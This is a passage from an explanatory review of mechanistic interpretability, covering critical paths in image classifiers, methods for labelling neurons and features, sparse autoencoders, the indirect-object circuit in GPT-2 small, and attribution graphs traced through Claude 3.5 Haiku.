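Random weights help to show whether training matters. But to test whether the selected channels are special within the trained network, you could pick 500 other channels at random, with as many in each layer as the critical path has, close all the rest, and train the gates on the ones you picked. If these channels recovered the label about as often as the critical ones, there would be no reason to prefer the critical path as the explanation.

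Yavuz found a case where comparison with random neurons misleadingly suggested that 12 selected neurons helped a model identify capitals. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting the selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. These neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so the model depended on them without getting any information from them about which city was the capital.

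Wang and colleagues also tested critical channels by setting them to zero. Some of the channels whose removal did the most damage might have been of this general-purpose kind. Replacing a channel's map for the sheepdog with its map for a teapot would better test whether the channel carries information about the dog.

### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort evidence about networks by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, known as the causal ladder. Its rungs are association (two things occur together), intervention (changing one thing changes another) and counterfactuals (changing one thing would have changed another in this particular case). Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Applied to critical paths, the ladder looks like this:

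| Rung | Evidence about paths | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Similar photographs have similar paths | Paths carry information about what is in the picture | Whether the network uses that information |
| Intervention | Accuracy falls when critical channels are off | These channels matter on average for the photographs tested | Whether they matter for this photograph |
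| Counterfactual | The label changes when this photograph is rerun without channel 301 | The label depended on channel 301 in this case | What the channel does, and what happens with other photographs |

None of the rungs establishes that a path is the only one. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate claim, which requires a researcher to define a class of possible mechanisms and rule out the others. They say researchers often change a set of components, see the behaviour change, and call the set "the mechanism". The experiment shows only that changing these components is enough to affect the behaviour. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged the strength of a claim largely by its verbs, such as "encodes", so this figure doesn't mean that half the findings were wrong.

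Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify in practice. They are easier to verify for an image classifier, because the same photograph always produces the same activations and you can rerun it with one channel changed. You still have to decide what else to hold fixed. In the earlier network of four neurons, switching off the neuron that produced the output did not change it, because a dead neuron was not held fixed and could become active instead.

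*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an explanation as a simplified model for answering questions about the network. The researcher states which questions count, what form an explanation may take, and how to measure errors. An explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the smallest average error. For a critical path, the form is a setting of some 4,000 gates, and the only question is which probabilities the full network gives for this photograph. With so many gates and a single question, you would expect many settings to do about equally well. The penalty on open gates may favour one of them, but only because it imitates the output with the fewest open gates. To narrow the choice properly, you could require the path to also predict what the network does when someone covers the dog's ears or swaps a channel's map for another.

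Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to distinguish several further claims. A component may contain information that the network doesn't use. It may be causally relevant while its role remains unknown, and even knowing every component's role may not reveal how the roles depend on one another. Zebra finches illustrate the difference between relevance and role. Briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect depends partly on how the rest of the brain reacts. Switching off critical channels shows that they are causally relevant, but not what their roles are or how those roles depend on one another.

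An experiment in mice suggests how to compare two rival paths. While mice wait to move, both halves of a brain area show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. So either half could sustain the preparation and restore the other. If you had two critical paths with little overlap for one photograph, you could similarly switch off each path, then both. If the label stayed the same with either path off but changed with both off, the network would have a backup, and it would be misleading to give one path as the reason for the label.

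### Does an explanation have to be unique?

People often accept more than one explanation of the same event. You can explain a rainbow by the laws of optics or by what sunlight does inside the raindrops, and neither explanation makes the other false. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) defends accepting more than one explanation for AI too.

Méloux and colleagues accept this, which is why they compared only explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying. Two critical paths for one photograph are rivals of this kind because both are lists of channels at the same level of detail, so the rainbow example does not apply to them. An interpreted circuit is easier to defend. If two circuits in different places run the same algorithm, one can give the algorithm as the explanation and treat the location as a detail. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the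 algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also argues that circuits with different structures can implement one computation. But this has to be checked in each case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which tracks how circuits change when researchers make different but defensible choices in their analysis, tested whether its alternative circuits were functionally interchangeable and found that they were not. Researchers cannot run this check on two critical paths until they have worked out what each path does.

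Another option is to seek an explanation that supports prediction and control, rather than the one true explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute in which critics warned that a method could work by activating dormant pathways, so that its explanations misrepresented the network. Defenders replied, in part, that the explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. A bare path offers some control, since it identifies channels you can switch off to break the decision. But, like the sheepdog list, it is little use for prediction. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a set of tests justifies trusting an explanation in other cases only if the tests rule out rivals that would behave differently in those cases. Two paths that both reproduce the sheepdog label could lead an engineer to opposite fixes for a mistake on another picture.

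Stricter criteria would reduce the number of candidate explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit, the obvious criterion, didn't single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who also question why one extra node should rule out an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring researchers to give a causal reason for every component they leave out. Schuster and Boge want a method to give consistent results when applied in relevantly similar ways, and only then ask whether different methods agree. The original critical paths do badly on consistency because they depend on the gates' starting values. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the examples used to find it change slightly.

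Criteria for a circuit can also be too strict, so that a researcher who applies them might find no circuit that qualifies. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) requires a circuit to recur across examples of one task and to differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. In the language models it studied, circuits made of large components met the first requirement but not the second, because they mostly contained the same blocks whatever the task. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but also changed from one example to the next.

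Most of these criteria concern location, so a path without an interpretation could in principle meet them. Even if they ruled out every path but one, someone would still have to choose among its interpretations. In the XOR network, a circuit had more than 500 interpretations on average.

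## Can the nodes on a path be given meanings that people understand?

Someone would have to describe each of the roughly 500 channels in the sheepdog list to turn it into the local explanation Zhang and colleagues had in mind. The usual method is to find the inputs that activate a channel most and look for something they share.

### Pictures that excite a channel

Researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network and pick out those that activate the channel most. If they all show pointed ears, "pointed ears" is the obvious label. Another method, feature visualisation, makes a synthetic picture. A program starts from noise, calculates how each pixel should change to raise the channel's activation, changes all the pixels slightly, and repeats. The result tends to look noisy, so researchers add constraints that favour more natural-looking pictures. This makes it hard to know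 how much of a picture reflects the channel and how much reflects the constraints.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether images that strongly activate a channel help people predict how it will behave. Participants saw such images for a channel in InceptionV1, then decided which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. People who saw no reference images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

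In a second experiment, experts had no clear advantage over other participants. Channels chosen at random were nearly as predictable as channels hand-picked for clarity. This is encouraging for critical paths, because the channels on a path aren't chosen for being easy to label.

But Borowski and colleagues deliberately measured the 92% under conditions close to the best case. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range, whereas many channels on the sheepdog's path may have intermediate activations. Participants also didn't have to name anything, and people can match two photographs by an odd texture without having a word for it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the channels have meanings in the survey's "understandable terms".

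### Names from a list and names people choose

Network dissection, a method developed by David Bau and colleagues, chooses the label by measurement. It uses pictures in which people have already marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts. A program enlarges the channel's map to the size of the picture, keeps only the positions with the highest activations, and compares this region $S$ with the region $T$ that people marked for each concept:

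$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}.$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the channel picks out 40 positions, the dog's ears cover 50, and 30 positions are in both regions, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. The concept with the best score over many pictures becomes the channel's label. Broden, a collection researchers use for this, covers 1,197 concepts. A channel that responds to something not among them gets the nearest available label or none.

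In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked five people to make up their own names for what a bird-recognition network relied on to identify 12 of its species. The layer they wanted to explain had 4,096 neurons, too many to name, so for each species they trained a small extra network to reproduce the original network's score from only five features. For each photograph, they kept the features that supplied 90% of the positive evidence, usually between one and three, and showed each one as a highlighted region of the bird. The participants sorted these regions into groups, named the groups, and could leave out any region that made no sense to them.

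For most species, participants left 20% to 40% of the regions unnamed. They largely agreed on which ones to omit, often because the highlighting fell on the edge of the photograph or on unclear background. Most participants named every important region in fewer than half of the photographs, though they could usually name at least one.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues then compared the groupings made by each pair of participants. When they matched each group from one person with at most one group from the other, the matches covered 78% of the regions that both had named. Within the matched groups, the names were equivalent for only 57% of the regions, even counting "beak" and "nose" as the same. If one name only had to include the other, as "wing" includes "open wing", the figure rose to 98%. So most of the disagreement was about how specific to be, although one person's "eye" could also correspond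 to another's "head and wing".

The names also fitted the features poorly. Only about half of the named regions had the most common name for their feature, partly because people used more names than there were features. And the names describe features of the small extra network rather than the original. The small network classified the birds about as accurately as the original, but, as with the gated network, matching outputs doesn't establish that it used the same evidence.

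### Descriptions written by a language model

Naming units by hand is also slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to complete a study of two units. At that pace, one person would need more than 100 hours for the sheepdog list.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated the work by having GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its description alone. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so perfect predictions would score 1.

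Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions of 300 neurons. These descriptions had all scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. For each neuron, they collected sentences with words that fitted the description and sentences with words that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the words that activated them fitted the descriptions. A neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". Another, supposedly for four-digit years, responded to 1959 but not 2003.

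A description with such errors can still get a high score because the score depends on only ten excerpts of text, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if a random excerpt happens to contain "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching it is

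$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%.$$

Among the 300 neurons, GPT-4's scores had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the descriptions (−0.1). But all 300 had scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect, so the score may still separate good descriptions from very poor ones.

### Two attempts to label a whole path

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) built *SUMMIT*, a tool that joins pictures of channels into a graph for each class InceptionV1 can recognize. For every training image, they record the most active channels in each layer and the channels in the previous layer that feed them most strongly. They add up these records over all the images of a class, then use a variant of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the channels that stand out for both their activity and their connections. The tool displays each of these channels as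 a synthetic image, along with ten patches of real photographs that activate it strongly. Hohman and colleagues called this graph an "attribution graph", a name researchers have since used for a different kind of graph in language models.

The graph for tench contains channels for fingers, hands and people. Channels for fish or scales first appear in a middle layer, and no channels respond to fins or to a fish's face. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found that most show a person holding up a caught fish. They then examined the lionfish, which people don't hold because of its venomous spines. Its graph has no channels for people but many for stripes and quills.

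This comes much closer to the survey's goal than a list of channel numbers does. Someone who reads the tench graph can predict that the network might fail to recognize a tench swimming alone, or might label a different fish as a tench when an angler is in the picture. But Hohman and colleagues didn't test such predictions, and they chose channels by how active they were. A very active channel may have little influence on the label, as Liu and colleagues found with the ball in the sheepdog photograph. The channels for hands might be active simply because there are hands in the pictures.

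Hohman and colleagues also removed five channels from all their graphs because these channels were highly active whatever the picture showed. One of the channels responded to the picture's frame. Leaving them out seems sensible when explaining how the network recognizes tench in particular, but Hohman and colleagues didn't check whether the network could recognize anything without them. It might depend on them, as Yavuz's language model did on its general-purpose neurons.

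Li and colleagues, whose retrained networks select which filters to run for each picture, labelled paths more directly. They covered part of a picture with black blocks and noted which filters the network no longer selected. When they hid a car's wheels, VGG-16 stopped using several filters in its twelfth convolutional layer, including 131, 410 and 474. Each of these three responds to a different part of the wheel. Filter 410 also dropped out when they covered the wheels of bikes and motorcycles, so they concluded that it detects a texture and shape common to all these wheels. Another filter dropped out whether they hid a cat's eyes, nose or mouth, so they labelled it a detector for the whole face.

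The blocks could have caused some of these changes themselves, because a picture with a large black patch is unusual. But hiding a cat's nose and hiding its mouth affected partly different filters, which would be surprising if the network had reacted only to the patches. Covering an equally large area with no wheel in it would have been a useful comparison.

Li and colleagues also measured how well filters matched the concepts in Broden. In the deeper layers of ResNet-18, groups of filters identified by covering a concept matched it about three times as well as single filters did. Single filters matched concepts poorly, even though any overlap above 0.01 counted as a match. In the last convolutional layer of the ordinary VGG-16, filters matched their best concept in 8% of images on average, and retraining raised this only to 9%. These figures are presumably low in part because most concepts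 appear in few images.

Covering objects in an image also fails to label some filters on the path. The retrained VGG-16 selected the same 60 filters in its last convolutional layer for all 50,000 validation images, so hiding objects in those images could not show what these filters do. Li and colleagues suggest that each one encodes several concepts, because the layer has too few filters for every concept to have its own.

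### Why one label is often not enough

A unit that responds strongly to unrelated things is called polysemantic. If channel 301 responds to both pointed ears and picket fences, neither label is right by itself. This may be less of a problem when explaining a single photograph of a dog, because you can see where in the picture the channel is active. If it is active on the dog's head, "ears" seems a fair label. But the later layers don't receive that label, and they may process the dog's ears partly as a fence.

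Conversely, one concept may involve many units, like the wheel. Huang and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 XL. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from the activations of the 16 neurons with the most relevant descriptions. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for perfect detection, was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons from the same layer. If almost any 16 neurons carry so much information about a concept, it's misleading to assign the concept to the few neurons whose descriptions mention it.

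Labels based on the strongest activations can also miss what a unit does the rest of the time. As Borowski and colleagues note, a feature that raises a unit to only 70% of its maximum may never appear among the top images. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, avoid this by comparing the activations of a whole layer, high and low. They divide each unit's activations by its largest absolute value, so that units with larger values don't dominate, and group images with similar overall profiles. A group might contain only zebras, even if the layer has no zebra unit and recognizes zebras by combining stripes, legs and a general animal appearance. But as with İrsoy and Alpaydın's clusters, the label then describes a group of images and doesn't give a meaning to an individual channel, such as channel 301.

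### Looking for better units

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to replace neurons with units that are easier to label. It is a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of learned "features", only a few of which are active on any one input. Suppose two channels respond to three objects as follows:

| Object in the picture | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
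| Ears | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 |
| Fence | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Both channels are polysemantic, and the fence is spread over the two of them. But each object has its own direction in the plane of possible activations, so a network can represent more objects than it has channels. A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions. In a standard version, it takes the list of activations $a$ and computes

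$$f = \max(0, Wa + b), \qquad \hat{a} = Df + c,$$

where $f$ lists the strengths of the features and $\hat{a}$ is an attempt to rebuild $a$ from them. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to make

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

as small as possible over many inputs. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the use of features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, much as the factor of 0.05 did for the control gates.

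One fence feature with a strength of 1 perfectly reconstructs the activations (0.6, 0.8). So do an ears feature at 0.6 and a wheel feature at 0.8, but their strengths add up to 1.4. Training favours the lower total, so the autoencoder uses the fence feature. This is correct if the picture shows a fence, but a dog beside a cart could produce the same activations, and the autoencoder would still use the fence feature. The method relies on such combinations being rare.

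The learned features still need labels, and people can sometimes use these to predict accurately when a feature will be active. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features and judged whether each feature would be active on a particular passage of text. Unlike the participants who matched photographs, the experts had to rely on written descriptions. Their averaged judgements had a correlation of 0.81 with the real activations and were right for 27 of the 30 passages. But the 30 features came from the 60 that had scored highest for interpretability, so we can't infer how well people would predict a typical feature.

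Other studies select in similar ways. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to reject features whose strongest activations mix unrelated meanings, along with labels as vague as "things" or "important words". *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* showed 21 people the top images for two features, one for leafless branches and one for water, and discarded the answers of anyone who gave no explanation, or only a very unspecific one, for both. These filters make sense for building a clean set of labels, but they're less suitable for finding out whether people can understand an arbitrary node, because that test has to count answers of "I don't know". A path may well include features that these filters remove.

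*C²R* (2026) proposes a remedy for two faults of sparse autoencoders, splitting and absorption. In splitting, one concept becomes several narrower features, so "dog" might become separate features for different breeds. In absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers. A "dog" feature might then be active on every breed except sheepdogs, and its label would be wrong for the sheepdog photograph we want to explain.

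The reconstruction is also imperfect, and no feature accounts for the difference between $a$ and $\hat{a}$, although the network may use it. The researcher adds the features, like the control gates, and the network itself never computes them. Language models with random weights also yield features that seem meaningful, so a convincing label doesn't have to reflect anything the model learned.

### What a node responds to and what it does

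Even if all these problems were solved, and channel 301 had the label "pointed ears" and responded only to pointed ears, we would know when the channel is active but not what effect its activity has. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, phrase the first two rungs of the causal ladder as the questions "What if I see?" and "What if I do?". A description of what activates a channel answers only the first question.

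Holmberg and colleagues doubt that a neural network can support answers to the second, since it has learned only associations between data and labels. Their doubt is reasonable for what we can learn about dogs from a classifier, but it doesn't apply to questions about the classifier itself, because a researcher can change any activation and observe the result.

Huang and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL by replacing the neurons' activations. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. If a particular neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about a different year should change the answer to match. They found little or no sign that neurons played the roles their descriptions suggested, even for the descriptions in which GPT-4 had been most confident. Those neurons could still have something to do with years.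 If many neurons carry the year together, changing one might make no difference, but a reader couldn't tell this from a description that mentions years.

Borowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that units with easily understood features play a less important role in a network. Researchers build critical paths from the channels that matter most, so if the same holds for these paths, their nodes would be particularly hard to label well.

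Tools for exploring features don't necessarily make up for this. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asked participants which features correlated with a classifier's "Sports" label and which with its mistakes. The answers can show where to look for a cause, but a feature for team names might correlate with the "Sports" label without affecting it, just as hands might correlate with tench.

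Two networks could even use channels with the same accurate label in opposite ways. For example, both might have a channel for grass. In one, the channel raises the score for "sheepdog", because most sheepdogs in the training photographs stood in fields. In the other, a later layer uses the same signal to give less weight to the background and more to the animal. If the dog were on a beach, the first network might fail to recognize it and the second might not. "Grass" would be the correct label in both networks, so to tell them apart you would have to follow the channel's output into the later layers, or change it and see how the score changed.

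## Do circuits with labelled parts succeed where bare paths fell short?

Researchers who study circuits in language models try to follow each node's output into later layers. They give each node a role, describe how the nodes' outputs combine, and then test this description by changing the nodes.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as the smallest part of a network responsible for a task, including the connections between nodes. A critical path for a whole task, drawn with its connections, would come close to meeting this definition, which doesn't require anyone to understand the nodes. But the paper defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into algorithms people can understand, and a bare path doesn't provide that translation. One way to judge a translation is by whether it helps a reader predict what the model will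 do with a new input.

### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. The heads and neurons add their outputs to a running total for each token, and later layers read from this total.

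Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". (Kevin Wang, the first author, isn't the Wang who proposed critical paths.) The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the other one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

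They propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. Their circuit for this has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | Use that record to detect, at the second "John", that the name is a repeat |
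| Duplicate token heads | Detect the repeat directly, by matching the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" if the regular name movers are missing |

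To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with the contribution it made when the model read a similar sentence about three unrelated people. If the right name's lead shrank, the head had helped produce that lead. After finding the name movers this way, they searched for the heads that influence them, and then for the heads that influence those. They call this technique path patching.

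They then tested the roles. If a name mover copies names, it should copy any name, so they passed the model's internal representations of single names through each head's weights. For all three name movers, the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They tested the S-inhibition heads by replacing what these heads send to the name movers. The name movers then attended more to the first "John".

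The S-inhibition heads send the name movers both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The position matters more, which would have been hard to guess from the algorithm. When the researchers gave the heads that detect repeats a false position, the right name's lead fell almost as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had very little effect.

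### Where the account of the name circuit runs out

The researchers also tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with the same structure but three random names, and the right name kept 87% of its lead. Averaging removes the information about which name is which but keeps whatever is the same in every sentence. This is a better test than setting a head's output to zero, because later layers may rely on its usual output, as Yavuz's model did with its general-purpose neurons.

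How closely a circuit reproduced the model's behaviour was a poor guide to whether it was complete. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's average lead, whereas the full circuit was 0.46 short. If the researchers had selected the circuit only for reproducing the output, as Distillation Guided Routing does, they would have had no reason to include those heads.

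They discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. To their surprise, knocking out all the name movers they had found cut the right name's lead by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying, much as the dead neuron did in the earlier four-neuron network.

To check for further gaps of this kind, they introduced a test of completeness. Let $F$ be the average lead of the right name, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit. The circuit is complete if

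$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every choice of $K$. In other words, knocking out the same heads should do about as much damage to the circuit as to the model. This was true for sets of heads chosen at random and for whole classes of heads. But when they used a search to look for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original lead. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation, so something in the model does this task in a way the circuit doesn't capture.

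The circuit also leaves out the model's neurons, which the researchers kept intact in all their experiments. Removing every block of neurons after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task.

Even so, the roles helped the researchers predict how the model would handle a new kind of input. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough by itself to cause the errors.

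A bare list of 26 heads would not have suggested this experiment, though the researchers admit that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. The prediction was only partly right. Taken literally, the three-step algorithm gives no answer when both names occur twice, because it discards both. The model still preferred the right name in about 77% of these cases. The researchers could therefore use the description to predict which inputs would make the model less reliable, but not what it would answer.

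It also covers only the choice between the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right. This is well below 99.3%, presumably because the right name there has to beat every other token, not just the other name. An account of how the model chooses between Mary and John may explain little about a prompt where it chooses neither.

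### Tracing one prompt through Claude

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method that, like a critical path, explains a model's answer to a single input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The method produces a graph of learned features, which the papers call an attribution graph, though it is a different kind from the one Hohman and colleagues built.

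The method begins with a replacement model. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activations in a layer, whereas the network Anthropic trained, called a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the computation that the neurons perform. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

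Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds their weights, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ estimates the output of the neurons in layer $\ell$. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalizes the use of many features at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

The features imitate the neurons only roughly. Ameisen and colleagues tested them on a smaller, 18-layer model, using text where the model's top prediction was correct but its confidence was below 80%. When they replaced the neurons with features throughout the model, it predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

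To explain a single prompt, they therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, at each layer to make up the difference. They also freeze which tokens each attention head reads from. The corrections guarantee that the corrected model's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, just as freezing neurons did in the networks that Khakzar and colleagues used for their heat maps. The match therefore isn't evidence that the corrected model works in the same way as the original.

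With these parts frozen, one feature's influence on another is the first feature's activation times the weight between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it adds 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. This is activation times gradient again, but applied to each connection, so the graph shows where a feature's influence goes as well as how much the feature matters.

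A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning it typically removes about nine in ten nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers read passages of text that activate each feature, write a label, and group similar features by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to activate features that promote the word "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

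They tested this in the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time:

- Without the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals.
- Without the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

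This is a much more demanding test than switching off critical channels. If you switch off a channel in the sheepdog's path, you can predict only that the label may change. To predict "Sacramento", the researchers had to know what the features stood for and how later features would use them. Some replacements from outside the United States required stronger activations than the states did. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit, but very strong activations might also work through a hidden pathway.

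Some of the other checks are less informative than they look. When the researchers suppress a feature, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the results for features before that layer must agree with the graph's direct effects. The researchers therefore regard changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence.

The Dallas graph doesn't help much with predicting answers to new prompts, because anyone who knows the capital of California would expect the model to answer "Sacramento" to the Oakland prompt. Lindsey and colleagues' more useful finding is that Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This suggests that the model is especially likely to make something up when a person's name is familiar but the model has little information about that person. Lindsey and colleagues found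 some evidence for this when they asked for a paper by a researcher whose name was familiar to the model, and it invented an answer.

They also found that Haiku often plans the end of a rhyming line before starting it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit". But they found such features in only about half the poems they examined, so a reader couldn't rely on finding them in a new poem.

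### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and they say that even in those, the account captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attribution graphs show what information the attention heads move, but not why they move it from one token rather than another. The name circuit in GPT-2 small depends mainly on which token the heads attend to, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing which name the name movers attend to. An attribution graph of the sentence about Mary and John would therefore leave out this effect.

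The transcoder can also misrepresent the order of the steps. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated features into one early step. This graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful to the model if the model does use the longer chain.

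When the same change was made in the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Across individual pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the later feature of removing the earlier one. So a single arrow in a graph is a fairly good guess about the original model, but a long chain of arrows is less certain.

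According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

### Training a network to have fewer connections

A replacement model is necessary partly because the original has so many connections. Another option is to train a new model with most of its weights fixed at zero, as OpenAI did with its weight-sparse transformers in November 2025. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count weight-sparse training among the methods that make a network interpretable by design.

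OpenAI's researchers use learned masks to find circuits in these models. These masks are similar to control gates, since both methods use an optimizer to learn which nodes to keep for the task, with a penalty for keeping too many. But a mask can only keep or remove a node, whereas a control gate can also amplify it.

Suppose a neuron in an ordinary model reads from 2,000 others. To label it, you would probably look at the texts that activate it most and guess what they have in common. Now suppose a neuron in a sparse model reads from only two, one that counts opening quotation marks and one that counts closing ones, and computes

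$$\text{ReLU}(\text{opening} - \text{closing}).$$

You can see from the formula that it is active inside a quotation. You can also predict that it will stay active to the end of a text with an unclosed quotation, even if no such text has ever come up. You might not have learned this from a label based on the strongest activations.

The example is invented and assumes that the two earlier neurons have accurate labels. A real circuit would support such predictions only as far as its labels were accurate and the nodes outside it didn't matter. As with the retrained classifiers of Li and colleagues, understanding a network built this way doesn't explain the decisions of an ordinary one.

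### How much of a neuron's effect passes through one head?

Ordinary models may sometimes have small circuits too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines how a language model chooses between "is" and "are". The verb should be singular after "The key to the cabinet" and plural after "The keys to the cabinet", so the model has to carry the subject's number across the words in between.

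In Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, they found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject are highly active when it is plural. The head carries this information to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons adjust the scores of the two verb forms. Some of these eight shift the scores towards the wrong form, rather like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

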